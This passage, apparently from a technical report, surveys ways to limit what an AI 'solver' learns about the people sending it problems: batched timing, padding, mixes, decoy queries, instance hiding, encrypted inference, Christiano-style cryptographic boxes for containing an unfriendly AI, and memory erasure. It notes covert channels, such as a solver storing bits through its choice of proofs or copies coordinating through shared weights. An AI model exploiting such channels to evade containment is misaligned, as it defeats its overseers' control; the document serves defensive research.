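Suppose the institute's software sends the solver eight problems at six o'clock every evening, including weekends and holidays. Staff write about ten problems a day from Monday to Friday, so a queue builds up during the week and clears by Sunday. If fewer than eight problems are waiting, the software adds fillers, which are problems nobody needs solved, to reach eight. It then sorts the batch alphabetically or shuffles it. Neither order reveals more than the unordered set does, because alphabetical order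 depends only on the problems themselves and shuffling is random.

This timetable hides when staff finished each problem, how many they wrote that day and which they sent first. On a day with ten problems, the times could have revealed up to 67 bits of information and the order another 22. Batching does not hide the problems themselves, and it still roughly reveals when they were written, because problems written on the same day tend to be sent together.

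This timetable needs few fillers, since a year has 2,920 places for about 2,500 problems. Delay is a bigger drawback. The institute sent its second chain problem forty minutes after the first, but under this timetable it would have to wait until the next evening. An investigation with ten steps would take at least ten days. The software could cut the wait to about an hour by sending three problems every hour, day and night, but nine in ten would then be fillers.

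Some experimental evidence supports releasing a batch together. *Mirage* (2026) defends language model servers against users who try to work out other people's prompts from the timing of replies. It releases the replies in each batch together, in a fresh random order. Attackers who relied on the order failed on all 120 targets.

An outsider who sees only encrypted traffic can still measure the length of each problem, unless the software pads them all to the same length. Padding makes no difference to the solver, which can ignore the blanks. Padding everything to one size and sending it at a constant rate protects chatbot traffic well, but it uses a lot of bandwidth and slows the replies. McDonald and Bar Or therefore tried methods with less overhead against their classifier for detecting questions about money laundering. Adding random amounts of padding lowered its score on GPT-4o mini from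 97.5 per cent to 92.9. Injecting fake packets at random intervals lowered it from 98.1 to 93.3 on another service running the same model, and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. Sending five pieces of text at a time removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested, but for GPT-4o mini the score fell only to 94.8.

### Schedules that adapt

A fixed schedule needs filler outputs whenever there is nothing to send. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a way to avoid them. Software between a computer system and an observer holds each output until a time it has predicted in advance. As long as every output is ready by its predicted time, the outputs arrive regularly and the observer learns nothing from their timing. If an output is late, the observer learns that the prediction failed, and the software switches to a slower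 schedule.

In the institute's case, software might release one problem from a queue every hour. If the queue is empty when a release is due, the prediction has failed, and the software doubles the gap to two hours, then to four after the next failure, and so on. An observer who knows this rule can work out every release time from the times of the failures, so the timing contains no other information. Over T hours, the gap can double only about log₂ T times before it is longer than T. Each failure happened at one of at most T moments, so specifying it takes at most log₂ T bits. The total leakage is therefore at most roughly (log₂ T)² bits.

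Zhang, Askarov and Myers, in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, give a more exact limit. For M requests of a single type it is

log₂(M + 1) × [log₂(T + 1) + 1].

With 2,500 problems in the 8,760 hours of a year, that comes to 159 bits. If the institute could choose each hour whether to send a problem, the times could carry up to 8,760 bits. A second year on the predicted schedule adds only 26 bits to the limit.

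The drawback is that the schedule never speeds up again. At first the institute's queue soon empties, because staff write only fifty problems a week. Once the gap reaches four hours, the software releases 42 problems a week and the queue grows by eight a week. After fifty working weeks, about 400 problems are waiting, and a new one takes more than nine weeks to reach the solver. A rule that let the schedule speed up would shorten the queue, but those changes in speed could leak information too.

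Better predictions reduce this delay. Zhang and colleagues let the software use any public information, such as the type of each request, and tested it on a web page that sends 49 requests to load. With two types of request, the page took almost three times as long as normal to load. With seven, it took about 30 per cent longer than normal, and the leakage stayed below 850 bits for 100,000 requests. Treating all 49 requests as separate types made the page no faster than using seven, and by their formula, the leakage limit was about 4,900 bits for 100,000 requests.

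The institute has to be careful about what it treats as public, because information a competitor can already find may still be new to the solver. For example, the institute posts its opening hours on its website, but the solver has never seen the website and could learn about those hours from a schedule that pauses at night.

The limit also applies only to the total. If only one of the institute's projects ever leaves the queue empty, a single failed prediction reveals that project.

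### Why random delays protect less

Random delays are easier to add than a schedule, but the information they leak grows in proportion to the number of problems. Suppose each problem is equally likely to be ready in the morning or the afternoon, independently of the others, and a random delay makes it appear to come from the wrong half of the day one time in four. The observer then gains about 0.19 bits per problem. At 2,500 problems a year, that is 472 bits every year.

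If the secret is a fixed habit, the leakage can't exceed the size of the secret, but repeated observations average out the noise, as they did with the randomly flipped day and night labels.

### Pooling problems with other senders

Several institutes could send their problems through a shared relay. The cryptographer David Chaum described such a relay, called a mix, in 1981. It collects encrypted messages from many people, removes a layer of encryption from each, and forwards them as a batch in a different order, so that nobody can match the incoming messages with the outgoing ones. The solver would see the problems without learning which institute sent each one.

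The solver still reads the text, so it may be able to sort the problems by notation or subject, much as Pham and colleagues grouped conversations by author. The institutes also have to trust the relay's operator or chain several relays run by different operators, and they have to wait for other senders to fill each batch.

A mix can fail even if its encryption is perfect. Suppose each batch contains a hundred problems from many institutes, about 10 per cent of them lattice problems. Our institute contributes one problem to some batches, always a lattice problem. An employee of the solver's host can see when the institute contacts the relay. Batches without the institute contain 10 lattice problems on average, and batches with it contain 10.9. The number varies by about three from batch to batch, so the difference can't be detected by comparing two batches. But after 200 batches of each kind,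 the gap is three times the standard error, which is strong evidence that the institute works on lattice problems.

This is a statistical disclosure attack, which the computer scientist George Danezis published in 2003. The institute can defend against it by contributing exactly one problem to every batch, using a filler if necessary, because the employee then has no batches without the institute's problems to compare.

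Differential privacy offers a stronger result, called privacy amplification by shuffling, if each sender randomises a message before it enters the batch. Suppose developers need to know how often people accept a new version's answers. Software reverses each of 1,000 verdicts with a probability of one in four, then shuffles them. Seeing one of these randomised verdicts with its sender's name would change the odds on what that person really decided by a factor of three, an ε of 1.1. After shuffling, an observer sees only the total number of acceptances. Changing one person's real verdict moves the expected total by half, while the random reversals typically move it by about 14. Seeing the total therefore usually changes the odds on any one person's verdict by only about 4 per cent.

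Without the random reversals, an observer who already knew 999 of the verdicts could subtract them from the total to get the last one. The reversals protect against this but add a typical error of nearly three percentage points to the developers' estimate of the acceptance rate.

The method does not work for the problems, because software can't randomise their text. It also doesn't help with retraining on individual verdicts, because a verdict is only useful there if it stays with its answer, and the answer may identify the sender.

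### Fake searches

A decoy is a problem sent only to hide which other problems matter. The best-tested decoys are fake web searches. In August 2006, Daniel Howe and Helen Nissenbaum released a browser extension that periodically sent random searches to the main search engines (Zimmer, 2006, *TrackMeNot Firefox extension obfuscates your search history*). They hoped to hide a user's real searches among "ghost" queries that looked the same.

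TrackMeNot sends decoy searches, by default about ten an hour. It picks phrases at random from a list that starts with phrases from news feeds and popular searches, and gradually replaces those on the list with words from the pages that search engines return. It can also send a burst of decoys when the user makes a real search, and imitate a person clicking on results.

Peddinti and Saxena, in *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, tested TrackMeNot, which sends fake searches alongside real ones, using the search histories of 60 AOL customers. They replayed one month of each customer's searches with TrackMeNot running, then trained standard classifiers on the customer's searches from the previous two months and a week of TrackMeNot's output from another machine. On average, the classifiers identified 48.9 per cent of the real searches and mistook only 0.02 per cent of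 the fakes for real ones. At ten fakes an hour, they would mistake one or two fakes a month for real searches. The share of real searches they identified ranged from under 10 per cent to 100 per cent, depending on the customer.

Sending more fakes did not help. For one customer, the best classifier found 56 per cent of the real searches whether TrackMeNot sent thirty fakes an hour or six hundred. In a test on two customers, the classifiers found about 90 per cent of the real searches from the words alone, but no more than 14 per cent from the times alone.

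This attack needs examples of the customer's earlier searches. When Peddinti and Saxena trained the classifiers on a different customer's history, the classifiers found no real searches. Standard programs for grouping similar searches without labelled examples also failed. A search engine usually has a customer's history, but a solver would have none when the institute first uses it.

Al-Rfou', Jannen and Patwardhan (2012), in *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all*, did identify real searches without a search history. They noticed that people search for related things in succession, while TrackMeNot picks its phrases independently. They therefore grouped the searches by similarity of meaning and labelled the largest group as real. In two small sets, of 79 and 131 searches, every search they labelled as real was real, but they found only 15 and 25 per cent of the real ones. In a set of 600, only one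 in eight of the searches they labelled as real was real. Over a longer period, phrases that TrackMeNot had taken from the same source began to form groups too.

The tests covered only a few people, but the method suits a solver well. The institute's two chain problems differ by a single link, and a solver can see that without knowing what either is for. A pair like this stands out among unrelated decoys, so Al-Rfou' and colleagues suggest making successive decoys more closely related.

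To hide its field, the institute needs decoys from other fields. *TrackMeNot* (2011) describes a setting in which the fake searches come from the same broad topics as the real ones. The search engine can then tell which topics interest the user but, if the fakes are good enough, not which searches within them are real. *Distortion Search, A Web Search Privacy Heuristic* (2025) objects that the general theme may be all an attacker needs, which is true of a competitor who only wants to know whether the institute works on biology or energy.

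### What repetition reveals

Suppose the decoys are perfect imitations. Each batch contains one problem on the institute's real topic and one on each of nine decoy topics, which the software draws from 1,000 possibilities anew for each batch. After the first batch, the observer has ten candidates for the real topic and no reason to prefer any of them.

The real topic appears again in the second batch. Each decoy topic has a 9/1,000 chance of appearing in each batch, so the expected number of decoy topics that appear in both is 1,000 × (9/1,000)², or about 0.08. More than nine times in ten, the real topic is the only one in both batches. Computer scientists call comparing batches this way an intersection attack. It requires only a memory of earlier batches or access to the logs, so it works even if the attacker can't tell real problems from decoys.

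| Batches seen | False topics expected in all of them | Decoy topics per batch needed to leave one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.0007 | 100 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 501 |
| 250 | almost 0 | 973 |

To leave the observer with even one false candidate after a year of working days, the software would have to send problems on nearly every topic in every batch.

The institute can avoid this by keeping the same nine decoy topics throughout the real project. The observer then still has ten candidates after 250 batches. If all 1,001 topics were equally likely at first, the leakage stays at 6.6 bits and the other 3.3 bits remain hidden.

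Persistent decoys require the institute to maintain nine fake projects alongside the real one. Each needs problems that build on earlier answers, reach dead ends and become harder at a believable rate. If only the real project responds to what the solver returns, the observer can pick it out. The solver also has to do about ten times as much work. When the institute moves to a new project, the fakes have to change at the same time or at equally plausible times. Otherwise, the observer can identify the real topic because it is the only one that disappears. The fakes must also be believable for this particular institute. An observer who has read its job advertisements for biologists will give little weight to nine fake projects on power grids.

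### Decoys for language models

Recent work has used language models to write the decoys. *PromptPET* (Yang, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs on the user's own computer and disguises sensitive details before a prompt reaches a chatbot. It can delete a detail, make it vaguer, replace it, or leave it in place and add a decoy. For example, it can add a request for a dentist to a user's request for a therapist. The chatbot answers the two requests separately, and the program discards the part about the dentist. The program recovers the right answer 97.6 per cent of the time.

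Tests of these methods used 2,182 real prompts, with GPT-4.1 acting as a chatbot company that builds a profile of the user. Privacy measures how far the profile moved from the one based on the original prompt, and usefulness measures how much of the original answer was kept. Both run from 0 to 1. Unaltered prompts scored 0.21 for privacy and 0.90 for usefulness, rather than 0 and 1, because the models' output varies a little from run to run. Adding decoys scored 0.77 for privacy and 0.76 for usefulness, while deleting details scored 0.59 and 0.63. When the program learned to choose among the four methods, it used decoys for 85 per cent of the details. Even then, the profile remained largely recoverable for 17.5 per cent of the prompts.

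These scores are for single prompts. Yang and colleagues don't consider observers who compare a user's prompts over time. Their program picks each decoy's category at random, so if someone asks about therapy five times, the decoys might be about a dentist once and a gym the next time, but therapy would appear every time, and an observer could infer that it was the real topic.

Jeong and colleagues tested decoys on the research agents whose requests they had reconstructed from lists of websites. For each real request, the agent also ran one or more fake requests on related subjects, written by a language model. The observer's score for recovering the purpose of the real request fell from 0.77 without decoys to 0.61 with one, 0.65 with three and 0.57 with five. The score did not fall steadily as decoys were added, and the test had only twenty requests, so the differences between the scores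 with decoys may not mean much. Shuffling all the visits should have made the real ones harder to separate, but it raised the score with five decoys to 0.65.

One test covered a week of requests and used decoys that suited a fictional person with conflicting traits. The observer's typical score fell from 0.90 to 0.68 for facts about the user's work, but only from 0.44 to 0.41 for demographic facts. It didn't change for habits and lifestyle.

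Sending less may work as well as sending decoys. When Jeong and colleagues cut the number of websites the agent used to a tenth, the score for purpose also fell to 0.61, and the quality of the agent's reports hardly changed. Each decoy adds another full set of searches. An institute might start by dropping problems it doesn't need solved, though it probably has fewer unneeded problems than a research agent has redundant websites.

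### Who writes the decoys

A decoy must resemble a real problem to hide one, but the features that make it convincing can reveal information about people. Staff who invent decoys use their own notation and ideas of what sounds important. A language model's decoys reflect the human writing it learned from. According to Peddinti and Saxena, TrackMeNot also takes words from the results of the user's real searches, so its fake searches drift towards the user's interests.

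None of this matters much to an institute that only wants to hide its project from a competitor. Its best decoys are probably other institutes' real problems, sent through a mix. Those problems are as convincing as its own, they build on earlier answers, and the solver's work on them isn't wasted.

The same decoys make matters worse if the solver is meant to stay ignorant of people. Nine human-written decoys for every real problem give it ten times as many examples of human choice. A program like Ota and colleagues' theorem-finding agent could write decoys without using any human mathematics. But if Aksenov and colleagues are right that people work in a tiny, unusually compressible part of mathematics, decoys from outside it would be easy to recognise. The agent's preference for general theorems might bring its output closer to human mathematics, but nobody has tested whether a solver could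 tell the two apart.

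## Getting a problem solved without showing it to the solver

For a few kinds of problem, the institute can send the solver a disguised version that reveals nothing about the original, then work out the original's answer from the solver's reply. Cryptographers call this instance hiding. With decoys, the institute still sends the real problem, and an observer may pick it out.

### A logarithm in disguise

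The standard example is the discrete logarithm. If you multiply 5 by itself repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after division by 23, you get 5, 2, 10, 4, 20, 8 and so on, reaching every value from 1 to 22 before the sequence repeats. The sixth value is 8, so the discrete logarithm of 8 is 6. With a suitable prime of many hundreds of digits in place of 23, calculating a power is still easy, but cryptographers believe finding the logarithm is very hard for ordinary computers.

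Suppose staff want the logarithm of 8 to base 5, modulo 23. They pick a random number from 0 to 21, say 9, and multiply 8 by 5⁹. Modulo 23, 5⁹ is 11 and 8 × 11 is 19, so they ask the solver for the logarithm of 19. It answers 15, which they can check by calculating 5¹⁵. Multiplying by 5⁹ added 9 to the logarithm, so the logarithm of 8 is 15 − 9 = 6.

The solver sees only the number 19. Staff who wanted the logarithm of 3, which is 16, would also have sent 19 if they had picked r = 21. Each of the 22 possible problems turns into 19 for exactly one value of r, so the solver sees 19 with probability 1/22 whatever the real problem is. In a probability table like the earlier ones, all the rows are identical and the capacity is log₂(22 × 1/22) = 0 bits. This is true for any solver, however powerful, and any number of queries, as long as staff pick a new r each time.

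In *Instance-Hiding Interactive Proofs*, Mu and Vasudevan show that staff can also handle a logarithm nested inside another by disguising the outer problem, recovering its answer, then disguising that answer and asking again. But the solver still learns the prime, the base, when each request came, and that somebody wants logarithms.

The disguise works because multiplying by a random power can turn any of the problems into any other. Renaming the symbols in a theorem can't do this, because it leaves the structure unchanged.

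### Why the method fails for hard problems in general

Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian (1989), in *On Hiding Information from an Oracle*, asked which problems an asker with limited computing power can disguise from a powerful helper. Their main theorem is that such an asker can't get an NP-hard problem solved while revealing only its length, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" has a proof that is easy to check. The polynomial hierarchy is an infinite sequence of classes of problems, starting with NP, and it collapses if all the classes beyond some point are the same. Most specialists think it doesn't collapse, though nobody has proved this. According to Beaver, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1997), in *Locally Random Reductions*, the theorem holds even if the asker makes random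 choices and exchanges any number of messages with the helper.

The logarithms show roughly why. Suppose we have a record of one old exchange, in which the question was 19 and the answer was 15. We can then convince a sceptic that the logarithm of 3 is 16 by naming r = 21, which turns 3 into 19. Subtracting 21 from 15 and adding back 22 gives 16. The recorded exchange works for every problem because a perfect disguise makes all exchanges look alike. If an NP-hard problem had such a disguise, there would be short proofs of "no" as well as "yes", such as a short proof that a large puzzle has no solution, and the hierarchy would collapse.

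Deciding whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a given length is NP-hard, and so is finding the lowest-energy shape of a chain in standard simplified models. An institute that wants to be able to ask for any proof therefore can't completely hide its questions from a single solver.

Mu and Vasudevan extended the result to disguises that are almost perfect, so allowing a tiny leak doesn't help. The theorem doesn't rule out disguises that reveal something substantial, such as a problem's general type, or that hide the problem only from observers with limited computing power.

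### Several copies that never compare notes

The cryptographer Ronald Rivest proposed another way around the theorem, which is to divide the question among several helpers. Beaver and Feigenbaum proved in 1990 that this works for every yes-or-no problem, and later work restated their method in terms of polynomials.

Suppose staff want the product of 4 and 7 modulo 23, and that multiplication is too hard for them. They pick two random numbers, say 3 and 10, and add them to the pair (4, 7) once, twice and three times, to get (7, 17), (10, 4) and (13, 14). They send one pair to each of three copies of the solver, which return the products 4, 17 and 21. These products are consecutive values of a quadratic, and staff want the value just before them, which is always three times the first, minus three times the second, plus the third. This gives 12 − 51 + 21 = −18, which is 5 modulo 23, the same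 as 4 × 7 = 28.

Each copy sees one of 529 equally likely pairs and learns nothing about 4 and 7. But any two copies that share their pairs can recover both numbers. For example, doubling (7, 17) and subtracting (10, 4) gives (4, 30), which is (4, 7) modulo 23.

Any yes-or-no question about a text of m bits can be written as a polynomial of degree at most m, which takes m + 1 copies of the solver, or about 16,000 for a problem of 2,000 characters. A method by Beaver and colleagues needs only about 1,150 copies, but each would receive nearly 20 million numbers. Keeping the problem hidden even if any ten copies shared what they received would take about ten times as many copies.

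Copies of one solver are also poorly suited to this. *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990) shows that two helpers are enough if they have never conferred, even before the questions arrive. If they may have conferred beforehand, its method needs as many helpers as the question has bits. The copies have in effect conferred already because they have the same weights, so they could follow a common plan without exchanging a message. If developers later retrained the solver on the pooled records, its training data would also contain all the pieces together.

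The calculation each copy must do is an even greater obstacle. The polynomial matches the original question only when every input is 0 or 1. At a random point, its value is a weighted sum of the answers to all 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ questions of that length. A solver that can prove one theorem may be unable to calculate such a sum. Some problems, such as products and discrete logarithms, have enough structure to allow a shortcut, but a typical theorem doesn't.

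Two copies of the solver that give only yes-or-no answers can't solve a disguised NP-hard problem either, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This follows from a proof by Fortnow and Szegedy, which Pavan and Vinodchandran cite in *2-Local Random Reductions to 3-Valued Functions*.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it can't read. Craig Gentry built the first such scheme in 2009. *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* (Gentry, 2010) explains the idea with a simpler scheme that uses only whole numbers.

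The secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit, the owner takes a small random number, odd for 1 and even for 0, and adds a random multiple of the key. One encryption of 1 is 7 × 101 + 3 = 710, and another is 4 × 101 + 5 = 409. To decrypt, the owner finds how far the encrypted number is from the nearest multiple of 101 and checks whether that distance is odd.

Someone without the key can still add and multiply the encrypted numbers. The sum, 1,119, is 8 more than a multiple of 101. Since 8 is even, the sum decrypts to 0, which is 1 + 1 modulo 2. The product, 290,390, is 15 more than a multiple of 101, so it decrypts to 1. Any computation on bits can be broken down into additions and multiplications of this kind.

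The small random numbers, called noise, grow with every step. Multiplying by 409 again raises the noise from 15 to 75. The nearest multiple of 101 is now 26 above the product instead of below it, so the product wrongly decrypts to 0. Gentry's solution was bootstrapping, in which the computer runs the decryption procedure under a further layer of encryption. This produces a fresh encryption of the same bit with less noise, and accounts for much of the computation.

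This doesn't contradict the theorem of Abadi and colleagues, because the encrypted text still contains the whole problem. Anyone could in principle recover it, just as they could factor a product of two large primes, but the protection depends on this being too hard in practice.

### What a cryptographic box hides, and from whom

Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) proposes using this kind of encryption to contain a dangerous AI. The operators run the AI's program in encrypted form on a computer isolated from the key, and the AI's answer is encrypted too. They then destroy the AI and run an automatic check on the encrypted answer. They decrypt a single bit that shows whether the answer passed, and decrypt more only if it did. If the AI could detectably affect the world before anything was decrypted, somebody could use that effect to tell its encrypted program from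 a harmless one, which would break the encryption.

The box restricts what gets out of the AI, but it doesn't limit what the AI can learn about people from the text of the problem, which is the largest channel. The encryption hides the data from the machine's operator but not from the program the machine is running, so Christiano's AI can still "think and examine all of the data we give him". A solver running under encryption likewise receives the institute's chain of 300 links, works on it and can draw conclusions about whoever sent it.

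Staff could instead send the solver an encrypted problem and have it carry out the additions and multiplications of a fixed program on the data without being able to read it. But the solver would then contribute only computing power, because the method for solving the problem would already have to be in the program. A more useful arrangement is for the solver to write a general program for folding chains, which staff then run on their own chain. The solver learns that they are interested in chains, but not which one. If the institute has enough computers of its own, it doesn't need encryption. This arrangement works only where the program can do without the solver's judgement, which is less likely for a new theorem than for a standard optimisation.

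Encrypted computation has one side effect that helps keep a solver ignorant. Gentry points out that it has to follow a fixed sequence of steps and produce an output of fixed length, because stopping early would reveal something about the data. A solver run this way has no clock and gets the same compute for every problem. But the institute could get the same benefit by running the fixed sequence without encryption.

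*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) replaces homomorphic encryption with secure multi-party computation. The protocol randomly splits every number in the calculation among three or more hosts, much as staff split the pair (4, 7) above. No host learns anything alone, however powerful it is, but two that collude can read everything. In a demonstration with the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, the protocol made each step about three times slower. A large language model would be a harder test because the hosts have to exchange messages each time they multiply two hidden numbers. This method also hides the problem only from the hosts.

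### Which lemmas the solver looks up

A solver may look up known theorems in a library as it works, and the library's host can see which entries the solver fetches. If staff instead choose the entries and attach them to the problem, the solver sees their choice. Choosing 20 entries out of 250,000 can convey about 300 bits. Staff can avoid revealing this choice by attaching the whole library every time, but the problem statement still shows which definitions it uses.

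Private information retrieval hides a choice from the library's host. Benny Chor and colleagues, who introduced it in 1995, proved that nothing much better than copying the whole library is possible with a single host of unlimited computing power. With two hosts that don't compare notes, it can be much cheaper. Suppose the solver needs lemma 5 out of eight, and treat the text of each lemma as a long number. Software between the solver and the hosts picks a random set, say lemmas 1, 4 and 7, and asks one host for their sum. It asks the other for the sum of lemmas 1, 4, 5 and 7. The difference is lemma 5, but each host has seen only a random set. (If the random set already contains lemma 5, the software leaves it out of the other request.)

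Homomorphic encryption makes short messages possible with a single host, but the host normally has to process every entry for each request, because it would know that any entry it skipped was not the one requested. SimplePIR, a system published in 2023, processes about ten gigabytes a second on each processor core, so a lookup in a one-gigabyte library takes about a tenth of a second. Gentry notes that askers can reduce the work by revealing something about which entry they want. Revealing which hundredth of the library contains the entry cuts the work by a factor of 100 and leaks up to 6.6 bits.

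Oblivious RAM protects a program that both reads and changes data in somebody else's memory. Path ORAM, a common design, arranges the memory as a tree and keeps each entry somewhere on the path from the root to a random tip. To fetch an entry, the program reads the whole path, assigns the entry to a new random tip and writes the path back. With about 260,000 tips and four entries at each node, it reads and rewrites 76 entries to get one. Kasper Green Larsen and Jesper Buus Nielsen proved in 2018 that if the program handles requests as they arrive, the overhead must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the memory's size. That overhead is acceptable for looking up lemmas, but neither method hides anything from a solver that chooses what to fetch.

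### What encrypted inference costs

Running a language model under encryption has become much faster, but it is still very slow. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported running Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion parameters and is small by current standards, on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, or about a hundred words. This took 366 seconds on one Nvidia H100 processor. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for 128 encrypted tokens with a model of the same size on one processor of the same type, and 25.3 seconds on eight.

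These times cover only reading the prompt. *Cachemir* (2026) gives 1.61 minutes for each token the same model writes. At that speed, a 10,000-token proof would take about eleven days to write.

An H100 can read the model's 16 gigabytes of parameters from memory in about five milliseconds, so processing a short prompt without encryption should take roughly a hundredth of a second. By this estimate, the system from You and colleagues is about 10,000 times slower on one processor. *FHE Can't Save Us* (2024) gives a range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 times, and argues that this overhead makes cryptographic boxes impractical. In a comment on *AI Safety Bounty for Practical Homomorphic Encryption*, a writer who appears to be Christiano doubts that even a tenfold overhead would be acceptable, and expects less demanding protections to do more good.

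Memory is another limit. In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026), a fully encrypted version of a model that reads DNA completed one of its blocks, but running the blocks in sequence needed more than the processor's 80 gigabytes of memory. The alternative was to send intermediate results back to the user, who decrypted them, did the difficult steps and encrypted the results.

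If an institute only wants to hide its project from the company hosting the solver, the encryption works, but it slows the solver ten-thousandfold. Fan and colleagues also treat prompt length and running time as public, and their guarantee excludes access patterns and physical side channels. An institute that could tolerate such a slow solver would probably do better to run it on its own machines.

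### Whether the encryption will hold

The systems for Llama rely on a problem called Ring-LWE, which amounts to solving a structured set of equations with small random errors added. The equations would be easy to solve without the errors, but nobody has proved that the errors make them hard.

AI has recently weakened some related cryptography. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) discusses two attacks that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found. One is on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other improves on known attacks against a shortened version of the standard cipher AES. Neither breaks Ring-LWE. Like Ring-LWE, HAWK uses lattices, which are regular grids of points, but its security depends on how hard it is to find a rotation that turns one lattice into another.

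The HAWK attack is still a reason for caution. The scheme had survived two years of expert review, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Particular constructions can also be insecure even if Ring-LWE itself remains hard to solve. In one, a step that encodes the data cancels out some of the permitted kinds of error, so anyone can usually calculate the secret key from the public key.

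An outsider can copy encrypted problems now and keep them until someone finds a way to break the encryption. The risk is therefore much lower for a project that must stay secret for three years than for staff information that will still be sensitive in thirty years.

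## Limiting what the solver remembers, and what retraining puts back

Encryption can't hide a problem from a solver that has to work on the problem itself, but the institute can still limit how long the solver keeps what it learns. Software erases the solver's working memory after each run, called an episode. If nothing else survives, the solver starts each problem with no information from earlier ones.

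### What S bits of memory allow

If the software lets the solver carry S bits from one episode to the next, its memory can be in at most 2^S states. Counting these states limits leakage in the same way as counting distinguishable queries, so the solver can hold at most S bits about all the earlier queries together, whatever they contained and however capable it is. A solver that carries nothing over is limited to what the current episode shows.

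Erasing a solver's memory works best against weak evidence that builds up. When software randomly flipped the "day" and "night" labels on problems, a solver needed about 10,000 labels to be confident that most of its problems came during the day. A solver that forgets each label after one episode can change its odds on that question by only about 4 per cent before returning to the original odds.

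Erasing the solver's memory does little when a single problem reveals a lot. A specification of 500,000 characters contains as much text as 250 ordinary problems, or five weeks of the institute's work, and the solver reads all of it in one episode. A limit on memory should therefore be paired with a limit on the length of each input.

### Where memory survives

The bound counts everything that persists and can affect a later episode, including things people don't usually think of as the solver's memory, such as a file left on the machine or, less obviously, a cache. Companies that run language models often store the intermediate results for the opening of a prompt so that later prompts with the same opening run faster. A solver that can measure its own speed could therefore tell whether somebody had recently sent a similar problem.

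A growing library of proved lemmas is harder to give up. If the institute adds 2,500 lemmas a year at 2,000 characters each, the library gains 40 million bits a year. Even if staff fix the statements in advance, the solver chooses the proofs, and it could store 2,500 bits a year by choosing between two equally good proofs of each lemma. Software can prevent this by keeping only the statements once a program has checked the proofs, but the statements still show what staff wanted proved. A fixed public library avoids both problems.

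The staff also remember earlier episodes, and when they paste part of an old answer into the next problem, they give the solver back something it wrote. A 2,000-character answer can carry 16,000 bits this way, even though the software has erased everything it controls.

These loopholes exist because memory is useful. A mathematician guiding a solver through a long proof doesn't want to explain the failed approaches again every morning. Without memory, the solver repeats work, and staff have to include earlier results in each new problem. By the tenth step of an investigation, a single problem may contain everything from the previous nine, so erasing memory between steps protects very little.

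It seems more sensible to let an episode last for one investigation and erase everything before the next. The solver can then learn a lot about one project but can't compare projects to work out how the directors choose them. If it needs some continuity, staff could let it pick 20 entries from a fixed library of 250,000 and keep only that selection, which carries about 300 bits. That is more than enough to name a project but far too little to record the year's problems.

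### When a small memory prevents learning

A memory limit prevents a solver from learning some secrets at all. The best-known example is parity learning, where the secret is a row of n switches, each either on or off. Each sample picks a random set of the switches and reveals only whether the number switched on in that set is odd or even.

Slightly more than 1,000 samples are usually enough to determine the settings of 1,000 switches. Each sample is an equation, and a learner can solve them all by standard algebra. But storing the equations takes up to a million bits, or about 250,000 with a more economical method. A learner could instead try every setting of the switches in turn, which takes little more than 1,000 bits of memory but an exponential number of samples.

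Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that no method between these two does much better. Any learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with n. For 1,000 switches the threshold is 40,000 bits, enough to store about forty samples. The theorem does not give the number of samples for a particular n, but it holds however much computing power the learner has.

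The proof treats each state of the learner's memory as a set of equations that the learner has established. The chance that random samples will lead to any one state with many equations is tiny, and shrinks exponentially with n². A learner with a small memory has too few such states for their combined chance to be significant. The theorem also assumes that the learner reads each sample only once. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) describes a weaker bound for learners that can read the same samples twice, where the number of samples needed grows exponentially only with the square root of n. This matters for retraining, which often goes through the same records several times.

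According to *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017), Raz's bound applies even to a learner who wants only an approximate answer, and later work extended it to cases where few of the switches are on. The bound does not apply to learning most facts about people. In parity learning, a single sample is useless on its own, because odd and even are equally likely to someone who knows nothing about the switches. But each problem that arrives by day is a little evidence that the senders work by day, and the solver only has to count these problems. A counter that goes up to 10,000 needs 14 bits, so the 40,000 bits that are too few for learning 1,000 switches can hold more than 2,800 such counters.

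Human habits are mostly regularities of this easy kind. To keep a solver from learning them, its memory has to be close to zero.

### The weights as a memory

If developers retrain the solver on the problems and answers from its use, its weights carry information from one episode to the next, and S becomes the amount of information those weights can hold.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random sequences to measure how much the models could memorize. Each sequence had no pattern to learn and held exactly 704 bits, because its 64 tokens were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. They then calculated how many fewer bits it took to describe the sequences with the trained model than without it. As they added data, the saving grew and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter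 in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

Other experiments give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 bits per parameter in another test with random data. Developers often retrain a model by adding a small set of new weights, called a LoRA adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports up to 2 bits per adapter parameter and treats its estimates as lower bounds.

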